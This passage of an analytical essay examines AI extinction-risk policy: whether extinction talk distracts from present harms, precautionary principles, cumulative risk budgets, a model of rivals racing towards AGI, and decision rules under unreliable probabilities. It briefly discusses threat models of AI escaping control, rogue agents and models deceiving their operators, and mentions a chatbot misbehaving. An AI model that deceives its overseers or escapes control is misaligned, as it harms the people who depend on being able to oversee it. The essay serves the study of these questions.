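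Swoboda and colleagues consider four ways talk of extinction might do harm. It might attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate policy, help companies shift discussion to the future, or lead politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. They find little evidence for any of these. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at preventing catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

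These examples show that politicians did not abandon present harms. They cannot show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.)

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. A second group read about AI's immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in similar writing. Participants rated how capable AI was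 of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
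|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. Only one fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. It did not appear again in the third and largest experiment. Of the increases, only the first was clearly significant after the correction, so the headlines probably had little effect on concern about immediate harms. People also considered those harms more likely than existential ones.

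This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation, because participants read a few headlines in a single survey, whereas lobbyists and advisers work on politicians for years. A participant can also rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry that hires 20 people to test whether models can help with biological weapons cannot spend the same salaries on checking hospital software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

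Researchers could test directly whether attention to extinction risk distracts governments from present harms by comparing similar countries before and after some of them took up extinction as a policy issue. They could check whether those countries then spent less on enforcing privacy and discrimination law, or passed fewer laws on present harms. Until somebody does this, critics can reasonably suspect that officials have been distracted, but they should not claim that the public has.

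### Measures that serve several priorities

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does today may make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms would also help prevent catastrophes. Richards and colleagues put present harms first, but they support two measures that people who fear extinction would also support. They favour research on detecting manipulation by AI, and they want to keep autonomous systems out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

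Several measures have this advantage, though they do not help every cause equally:

| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse | Present harms | Structural harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Reveal agents that exceed their instructions | Reveal attempted attacks | Reveal wrong decisions about patients | Reveal faults that recur across society |
| Better security for power grids and hospitals | Protects against rogue agents | Protects against criminals | Protects patients' data | Makes a disastrous blackout less likely |
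| Tests for manipulation | Catch models that deceive their operators | Catch models useful for fraud | Protect users | Help preserve public trust |
| People with the power to overrule AI | Can stop an agent | Do little | Can hear appeals | Keep some human influence |

Whether a measure serves everyone depends on its details. An incident form that covers only cyberattacks won't record that software put a patient at the back of the queue. A person with the formal power to overrule AI may approve hundreds of its decisions a day without reading them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade rules requiring human oversight when it costs them money, and countries to avoid adopting such rules while their rivals have not. They see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

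Kasirzadeh would have a central authority oversee the development of the most advanced AI, because a decisive catastrophe might leave no time for consultation. Regulators in fields such as finance and health would watch for smaller harms and share their findings, so that someone could notice when several problems were reinforcing one another.

Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the stress test from central banks, which use it to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A government could, for example, test how a city's hospitals, payments and emergency services would cope if the AI systems they shared failed for a week. The test would be much the same whether the cause was a rogue agent, a criminal or an ordinary software fault.

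Measures that reduce one danger but worsen another are harder to agree on. Restricting open-weight models may keep them from terrorists, but it also concentrates power in fewer companies, which is a structural harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen after AI enters society, by managing how people use it and ensuring they can meet their basic needs. A government that spent all its resources on inspecting the largest developers would have none left for that work.

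## When action and inaction both carry catastrophic risk

Some decisions about AI may risk a catastrophe either way. A government that lets developers continue may allow them to build a system that kills everyone. If it stops them, the world may lack a vaccine that AI would have helped to find, or a hostile state may build the system first. Critics doubt that precaution provides definite guidance here.

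### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution contradicts itself. In *Precautions & nature*, he argues that it "leads in no direction at all", rather than in a bad one. Regulation always creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids the regulation it requires. He thinks people who find its advice clear have looked at only some of the risks. He accepts weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's, which he believes no reasonable person could oppose.

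If the company with the conflicting virus tests releases its model, it might cause an epidemic, so the Wingspread version requires precautions. But suppose doctors could also use the model to design a vaccine against a natural epidemic. Withholding it would then threaten human health too, and again nobody has fully established cause and effect. The Wingspread version would therefore require the company both to withhold the model and to release it.

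One way to choose is to compare the worst possible outcome of each option, as an article in Lawfare recommends for AI. This favours restriction if only AI development could end in extinction. It doesn't help people who think a halt could end just as badly, for example because a reckless state would continue alone.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more general reply in a 2015 book on the precautionary principle. He uses the same three parts that Manson identified (a harm, a level of knowledge and a remedy) and adds two tests, which he together calls proportionality. Under *consistency*, a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it also forbids. Under *efficiency*, people should choose the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

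The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he would build a usable version. Decision-makers first choose a safety target and define the harm as missing it. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. The table applies this method to a ten-year halt in AI development, again assuming that AI would help doctors save 20,000 lives a year.

| Harm to prevent | Evidence required | Who halts | Is the halt consistent? |
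|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bare possibility | Everyone | No: perhaps only advanced AI could avert some other threat |
| Extinction | A plausible mechanism | Everyone | Yes, unless the halt itself could plausibly lead to extinction |
| Extinction | A plausible mechanism | One country | No, if a less careful rival would plausibly continue |
| 100,000 deaths | A plausible mechanism | Everyone | No: the halt would cost 200,000 lives |

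Steel therefore refutes the claim that strong precaution must forbid everything. The advice in the second row is definite, and the third row shows why someone might support a joint halt but oppose a halt by one country. Efficiency would still rule out the joint halt if a cheaper measure, such as compulsory safety cases, met the same target.

We still can't tell from this reply which row to use. In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a review of Steel's book, Munthe (2015) points out that both tests assess a precaution under a given version of the principle, not the version itself. A version that forbade every option would permit no precautions, but Steel's tests would not show that the version was wrong. Munthe thinks that choosing a version requires an ethical argument about how much people should give up for safety, an argument Steel tries to avoid. The second and fourth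 rows differ only in the size of the harm, yet they lead to opposite advice. Precaution can provide definite guidance about AI only after people have settled much of what they disagree about.

### Small risks that add up

Most defenders of the precautionary principle let people accept a tiny risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits, because otherwise people could hardly do anything. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, a principle that allows this must either overlook small differences in catastrophic risk or set a threshold. Both options create a new problem when people take the same small risk repeatedly.

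Suppose a regulator blocks any release that adds 1% or more to the chance of catastrophe. A model that adds 0.1% is approved, and so are 29 more like it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. The combined risk exceeds 1% at the eleventh release, although that release is no more dangerous than the first. A developer could also avoid the block on a model that adds 1% by splitting it into ten smaller updates.

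Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that precautionary principles must govern a series of choices over time. Vredenburgh applies the argument to AI. Under a precautionary principle, it may be right to go ahead with a single release that has a very small risk and large benefits, but it would probably be right to stop the whole series. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the single release or the series, and the two approaches disagree, so we can't look for an option that both favour. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose whatever time horizon suits their culture and circumstances. Given how they have handled climate change, she doubts they will choose one long enough to justify a ban.

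One remedy is to judge policies instead of single acts. The regulator would ask whether to permit releases of this kind at all, knowing that developers will make many of them. This is better, but the regulator must still decide how far ahead to look. With five such releases a year, the policy adds about 0.5% to the risk over one year and almost 5% over ten. The longer period seems right for extinction, because a disaster in the tenth year is as final as one in the first.

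The regulator could also set a cumulative risk budget, for example 1% for all releases over the next ten years. Ten releases at 0.1% each would use up nearly all of it. Developers could make 50 releases if they reduced the risk of each to 0.02%, so they would have a reason to improve safety. A company would also gain nothing by dividing a release into smaller updates.

However, a budget is hard to keep to. After ten harmless releases, a developer can say that those risks are in the past and that the next release adds only 0.1%. According to Thoma, this tendency to ignore past risks, along with vague thresholds, is one reason even principles that cover a series of choices can lead to procrastination. If the regulator agrees to reset the total to zero each time, the budget never stops anyone. The claim that the earlier risks are past is also partly false for AI, because people keep using old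 models. An open-weight model released three years ago may still help someone make a weapon today.

If the risks of AI are counted over a decade, the harm from delaying it should be counted over the same decade. When a medical model would save 20,000 lives a year, postponing it by one week leads to about 385 deaths, which may seem acceptable if the stakes are high. But a regulator who repeats that decision every week for ten years has halted the model for a decade without ever deciding to, and the delay has led to about 200,000 deaths.

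### Why rivals might race towards a disaster they both expect

The third row of the table is based on the assumption that a rival would continue if one country stopped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is a paper by the finance researcher David Tan about what follows from that assumption. In his model, two rivals are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost *I*. If the system is safe, the first to deploy wins a prize worth *V* and the rival gets almost nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same loss *D*. The probability *π* that it is safe rises with the time spent on safety research.

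When the rival gets none of the prize, the two expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves *πV* − *I*. Each side therefore wants to go first whenever its expected prize, *πV*, exceeds its costs, *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

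Suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion, development costs $1 trillion and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The table shows each side's expected payoff for two sizes of disaster.

| What happens | Disaster costs each side $100 trillion | Disaster costs each side $200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −$2 trillion | −$12 trillion |
| The rival deploys first | −$10 trillion | −$20 trillion |
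| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both would be better off if nobody deployed. But each expects the other to do so, and would rather lose $2 trillion than $10 trillion. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With the smaller disaster, the region runs from a prize of about $1.1 trillion, where going first begins to beat going second, to about $12.2 trillion, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. Doubling the disaster moves the upper end to about $23.3 trillion and leaves the lower end where it was. A worse disaster makes racing irrational in more cases without making anyone less likely to race. (The paper subtracts the two limits in the wrong order when it states this result, but the result follows from its equations.)

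Rivals race even harder if each believes it is more careful than the other. If one side thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, it expects to lose $20 trillion if the rival goes first and $10 trillion if it goes first itself, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first can lead to similar reasoning. Both sides may believe they are more careful than the other, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

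All this assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research institute RAND, in which both sides can still choose to hold back. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says his own model describes a race already under way.

Even in such a race, holding back might give the rival time to be more careful. If it raised the rival's chance of building a safe system from 90% to 99%, the expected loss from letting the rival go first would be $1 trillion, less than the $2 trillion from deploying. The size of the disaster would also matter again, because the two options would no longer carry the same risk. The model therefore shows how a race can trap both sides, but not that the United States and China, or the leading companies,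 are in that position. Tan places the present race inside the suicide region on a diagram without estimating any of the quantities.

### What could stop the race

Tan proposes two main ways to change the payoffs. In the first, a developer would hand over collateral before deploying AGI and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the collateral must be $200 trillion in the example, twice the loss each side would suffer, because a single developer ignores the harm to its rival. He concedes that nobody could pay this, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

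His equation seems to overstate the amount. In it, the developer loses the collateral only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance, but he writes that any uncertified deployment would forfeit it. If the loss is certain, $20 trillion has the same effect, though that is still far more than any AI company could raise.

The second proposal is to share the prize through a "windfall clause", a commitment to distribute much of the profit from AGI. In the example, the rivals would wait as long as is best for both only if the loser received about 48% of the prize. Sharing costs nothing in advance, but the loser must trust the winner to pay. If AGI gives its owner complete military and economic dominance, as the model assumes, it is hard to see who would enforce the payment. The proposal is more credible if the winner still needs its rival's markets, chips or cooperation.

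Inspections might also help for a time, because a leader that could see its rival was years behind would have less reason to hurry. But a rival that saw the leader was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system rather than lose, so Tan would combine inspections with sharing.

Tan does not expect a limited disaster to stop the race. It would convince both sides that a catastrophe could be worse than they thought, but that loss cancels out of the decision to race. It might also reduce their confidence in their own systems, which matters a little more. If the chance of a safe system fell from 90% to 50%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. He thinks a disaster would help mainly by persuading governments to introduce collateral or sharing.

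Some companies slowed down after the July break-in at Hugging Face, which gives limited support to a more hopeful view. But they slowed by only weeks, and a company several months ahead can do that without losing its lead.

### When safety measures raise the stakes

Tan wants developers to spend longer making AI safe. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that this may be a mistake. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, turning a fall that might break an ankle into one that would kill her.

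Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will eventually fail, meaning that it will directly cause at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Suppose a first failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the death toll of a first failure doubles every year it is delayed. If safety measures postpone it from the second year to the tenth, they raise the death toll from 20,000 to 5.12 million.

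The argument applies only to measures that help people build something more dangerous. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't lead to deadlier instruments, so the argument gives hospitals no reason to stop. It also doesn't apply to measures that stop developers from building more dangerous systems, such as a limit on computation. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. Anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to prefer halting development over adding safeguards that let it continue.

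Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, like hitting an ever smaller target with a dart, while doing damage requires no precision. Using AI to protect us from AI would not solve this, because even a brief period in which the danger got ahead of our defenses could be disastrous.

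How reliable safety measures must be depends heavily on how fast the danger grows. In the example, measures that might prevent failure altogether are worth using only if their chance of success is above 99.6%, because otherwise the expected toll exceeds 20,000. If the toll rose by 10,000 a year instead of doubling, the tenth-year failure would kill 100,000, and an 80% chance of success would be enough to break even. The first premise is also far from obvious because, as with the ruin formula, eventual failure isn't certain if the risk shrinks quickly enough with each new model.

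Another reply accepts that AI will fail but aims to limit the damage, as a net would catch the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus they expect AI to spread. But they doubt that such measures could contain a very powerful system, and they worry that people who feel protected will take greater risks. They admit that some measures could both prevent failures and limit the damage, just as handles fixed to the rock could make the climb safer and also slow a fall. Better security for power grids might do both by preventing some attacks and making others less damaging.

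The most serious problem is that the argument leaves out every failure after the first. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first attack will then be larger. Similarly, if developers resume work after a failure that kills 20,000 people, they will still reach the tenth year, and the larger disaster will happen in addition to the smaller one.

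Cappelen and colleagues answer that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and that a final AI catastrophe is not certain. They also suggest that AI that seems safe may attract more money and so bring the catastrophe closer. These are fair points, but the argument now works only if an early failure makes people stop or become much more careful, or if safety measures greatly speed up development. Otherwise, withholding a safety measure sacrifices people without helping to prevent or delay the final catastrophe.

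### Relying on an accident

In a separate article, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees that reflection is unlikely to succeed, partly because of the scope problem, but she objects to what she calls the "deploy and hope for accidents" strategy.

She imagines a regulator who believes that only an accident will create enough support for a ban, and who therefore interprets the safety rules loosely so that one will happen. Even if the plan saves humanity, the regulator has used the victims merely as a means of helping others. The comparison with the climber obscures this problem, because refusing her the chalk may save her own life, whereas the people who die in an early AI accident do not benefit from the ban that follows.

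Vredenburgh notes that the objection may not apply to a regulator who loosens the rules to promote economic growth without intending an accident. Many philosophers distinguish between intended harm and harm that is merely foreseen. But if nobody intends an accident, humanity's survival would depend largely on luck, because an accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to wipe out humanity. For accumulative risks, an accident may also come too late to serve as a warning.

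Vredenburgh's objection would hold only if governments left people in danger to make the lesson more convincing. Governments can still learn from accidents that happen despite reasonable precautions. They could draft emergency powers in advance and decide which kinds of incident would trigger them. They could also stage realistic drills or publish reports of near misses, which might persuade the public without anyone being harmed.

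### What would settle these disputes

Better evidence about a joint halt would help answer the paralysis objection. The United States and China could each let inspectors into a large data centre while a separate team tried to train a forbidden model there in secret. If the inspectors regularly caught the team, the fear that a rival would cheat would be a weaker argument against a halt. Researchers could also measure how much existing models contribute to medicine. If doctors could get most of the benefit from existing models, a halt on more powerful ones would cause fewer deaths than its critics expect.

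Regulators could check whether small risks are adding up by comparing serious incidents per million hours of use across successive models, including old ones still in circulation. If the rate fell quickly, that would suggest the total risk may stay small, while a steady or rising rate would strengthen the case for a cumulative risk budget. As with near misses in Weil's scheme, fewer minor failures would not necessarily mean a lower risk of extinction.

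Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run until January is a small test of the race model. If competitors bring their own runs forward, they are behaving as Tan predicts, but if they also wait, restraint by one company may encourage restraint by others. A single case will prove little, especially because OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on the same day. Researchers would need to study several delays and include the reactions of Chinese developers. They could also check whether companies that fall behind lose nearly everything, as the model also assumes.

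The most useful evidence on the argument about safety measures is what people do after a failure. Lasting changes make the second premise more plausible. But if people soon resume the same work in the same way, early failures have little protective value and there is no case for allowing them. The evidence from the Hugging Face break-in is mixed. OpenAI ended the hold on its largest planned training run within seven weeks, but by November it was training its frontier models without live internet access.

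## How to decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A regulator who sets a risk budget for AI releases has to estimate how likely each release is to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a tested way to do this. Some critics conclude that governments should disregard the existing estimates. Others think a government can act sensibly with poor estimates, or with none, if it follows the right rule.

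### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past cases, a model of how the event would happen, or a personal record of good judgement. They think none of these works for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the past records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Forecasters have compared extinction by AI to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. But none of those cases involved building a superintelligent system or losing control of one, the events a forecaster most needs to know about.

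A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI will need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct figure would not show whether people could control that AI.

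The remaining option is to rely on judgement, but estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 or more even among people who spent months trying to persuade one another, so a government needs to know whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that track records don't help much, because someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent record. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards forecasters according to the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Under the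 Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

This result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none happened, we would have reason to doubt him, because the chance of that would be only about 5% if he were right. Forecasting tournaments could include many more such questions. But someone who predicts bank failures well may not be good at predicting what a superintelligent system would do, so the lack of comparable cases is the more serious problem.

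Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as one. They don't mind if researchers or companies use such forecasts privately. It is fair to demand an explanation, but governments regularly spend money and restrict people based on judgements that nobody can test, for example when they prepare for a kind of war that has never happened. They owe the public their reasons, which can be good even when the probability estimates are unreliable.

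### Speculative risks

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if we don't know whether the true risk is zero but further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected imprecise measurements of an orbit that was already set, and better measurements soon ruled out a collision. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, and research is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by AI with unintended goals as speculative, and they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy.

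The distinction shows where research is most likely to help. But a speculative risk isn't necessarily small. Until the better measurements came in, a 2% chance of a collision was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. Loss of control also involves both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers may be able to find out whether a certain training method produces obedient systems, but not whether a company in a hurry will use it.

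### Refusing to estimate

A government that rejects every estimate still has to permit AI development or restrict it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official mentions a number. Knowing this break-even point makes the decision easier, because officials don't have to settle whether the chance is 1% or 10% when both are above 0.2%. They do have to know that the safeguard would halve the risk, which may be harder to establish than the risk itself.

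Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, which is sensible. They also advise against restricting AI development, and add that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. This is harder to reconcile with their scepticism, because it requires comparing two probabilities of the kind they consider unknowable. They do have a reason to examine high estimates more strictly than low ones, since people use high estimates to justify limits on freedom.

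Huw Price would put the stricter burden of proof on people who dismiss an existential risk. He thinks they need an exceptionally strong case because wrongly dismissing such a risk would do so much harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he defends the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Institutions already adjust their standards to the harm a mistake would do. An emergency room admits many people who turn out to be healthy so that it doesn't send home anyone who is having a heart attack. A criminal court acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones.

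Price offers commercial aviation as a rough standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident for every 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we might accept from a technology that threatens the species. His other example shows that an institution can be far from knowing whether it meets its own standard. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

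Price's principle is convincing as a rule about what to investigate, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next. An emergency room can accept false alarms because examining a healthy patient takes few resources. Studying AI risk also takes few resources, but halting AI for ten years would be a large sacrifice. Someone can therefore agree with Price that governments must take extinction seriously and still think a halt is premature.

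### When tiny probabilities take over

If we act on very small probabilities, remote dangers may crowd out everything else. Suppose humanity's future could contain 10^16 people. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, more than many diseases cause in a year. By this reasoning, anyone who can imagine a new way for humanity to go extinct can make a case for funding to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager and worry that it strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

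The result comes mostly from the size of the imagined future. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which is negligible. A 1% chance amounts to 80 million. Most people who want to restrict AI believe the risk is closer to 1% than to one in a trillion, so they don't need Pascal's reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a real 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, but they deny that anyone has shown the risk to be 1%.

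It is just as hard to show that the risk is tiny. Suppose a calculation puts the danger at one in a trillion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the danger is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten million times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom's observation that the chance of error often dominates the estimate when a risk is unlikely but severe. They reply that a model cannot be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong, so the corrected figure is also a guess. They are right, but this is also a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that the risk is negligible.

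A government can limit the problem by requiring a plausible mechanism, as Resnik does, and by asking how much a particular measure would reduce the danger. Many of the stranger scenarios fail the second test because nobody knows how to make them less likely.

### Averages, worst cases and insurance

The most common rule for decisions is to maximise *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that developing a more powerful kind of AI would bring $20 trillion of benefits if it is safe and $1,000 trillion of harm if it is not, while a halt would bring neither. Development then has the higher expected value if the chance of disaster is below about 2%. The rule is easy to apply if everyone agrees that the chance is 0.01%, or that it is 20%, but it gives no settled answer if people's honest estimates fall on both sides of 2%.

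*Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities, and here it favours a halt. But someone who always followed it would never cross a road to collect a prize. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls.

| Gardiner's condition | Does AI meet it? |
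|---|---|
| People have no probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have | Largely, for loss of control. Less so for misuse, because analysts can study earlier attacks |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Perhaps, if the gain is more wealth for rich countries. No, if it is a cure for a dying patient |
| The other options could have unacceptable outcomes | Yes, if continued development could cause extinction. But a halt could also have an unacceptable outcome if a reckless state carried on alone |
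| The outcomes under consideration are realistic | Disputed, because some experts don't think anyone can build an uncontrollable superintelligence |

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk, that helps to establish the first condition. People who want a halt can then no longer cite figures such as 10%, but they gain an argument for maximin, and their opponents have to dispute one of the other conditions. The second is the most promising one to dispute, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer cannot accept it, though someone who expects mainly cheaper goods easily can.

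Cass Sunstein rejects strong precaution because he thinks it forbids every option, but in the 2000s he proposed a separate rule for catastrophes. Under this rule, regulators would take the expected cost of even a very unlikely catastrophe seriously and pay somewhat more than that to avoid it, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than she expects to lose in fires. Where regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, he would let them guard against the worst case if doing so is not too costly and does not create comparable dangers.

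Suppose the chance of disaster in the example is 1%. Development then has expected benefits of $19.8 trillion and expected harm of $10 trillion, so it passes the ordinary test. If regulators count catastrophic losses double as a form of insurance, the expected harm rises to $20 trillion and development narrowly fails. Sunstein's rule therefore depends on how large a premium society is willing to pay. It clearly supports cheap measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but people would still dispute whether a long halt costs too much.

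### What waiting is worth

None of these rules accounts for the possibility that we might know more next year. Suppose an AI system would produce 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes a loss of 300 units. A company can deploy it now or wait one period.

| Strategy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 10 − (5% × 300) | 5 |
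| Wait, and learn whether the danger is real | 95% × 10 | 9.5 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | Deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15, so the company never deploys | 0 |

Deploying now looks acceptable if the only alternative is never to deploy. If the company could learn the truth by waiting, it would do better to give up the first period's benefit, because it could then cancel the system in the one case in 20 where it is dangerous. If the company has only a chance *q* of learning the truth and otherwise learns nothing, waiting is worth 9.5*q*, which is more than 5 when *q* is above about 53%.

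The dispute is therefore about whether the knowledge comes from delaying the technology or from using it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives several examples of use revealing problems that tests had missed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected people to have. Engineers improved self-driving cars over two decades by collecting data as the cars drove in gradually more realistic conditions.

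Suppose the company in the example first gives the system to a tenth of its users, who receive a tenth of the benefit, and this trial reveals whether the system is dangerous. If the harm is also a tenth as large, the trial is worth 1 − 1.5 + 9.5, or 9. That is nearly as good as waiting and learning, and much better than waiting and learning nothing. But if even the trial could cause the full loss of 300, it is worth 1 − 15 + 9.5, or −4.5. Gradual use is therefore a good way to learn about faults in hospital software, whose harm grows with the number of patients, but a bad way to learn whether a system would escape control, because one copy might be enough to cause the full loss.

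Developers can also take a middle course and study a finished system without releasing it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when it spent about three weeks confirming that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. Developers are more likely to learn something from this kind of delay than from a halt that begins before the system exists, but it exposes the company to whatever the system can do inside the laboratory.

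### Growth against extinction

Economists have built models that weigh the benefits of AI against the chance that it ends humanity. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should stop using a technology that brings very rapid growth and a constant risk of extinction. In the 2023 working-paper version, he assumes that AI would raise consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and carry a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use.

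Jones compares the two by putting a price on life. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as a 6% cut in consumption. Since growth adds 10%, society should use the AI. As people become richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption. When a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the risk is as bad as a 10% cut, and society should stop.

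How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. When gamma is higher, extra consumption soon adds little value.

| Gamma | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
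| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In this model, when gamma is 2, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing by only a sixth, so it would not justify more than a 14% chance of extinction. Economists commonly use values of 1 and above, and raising gamma from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to one in 25.

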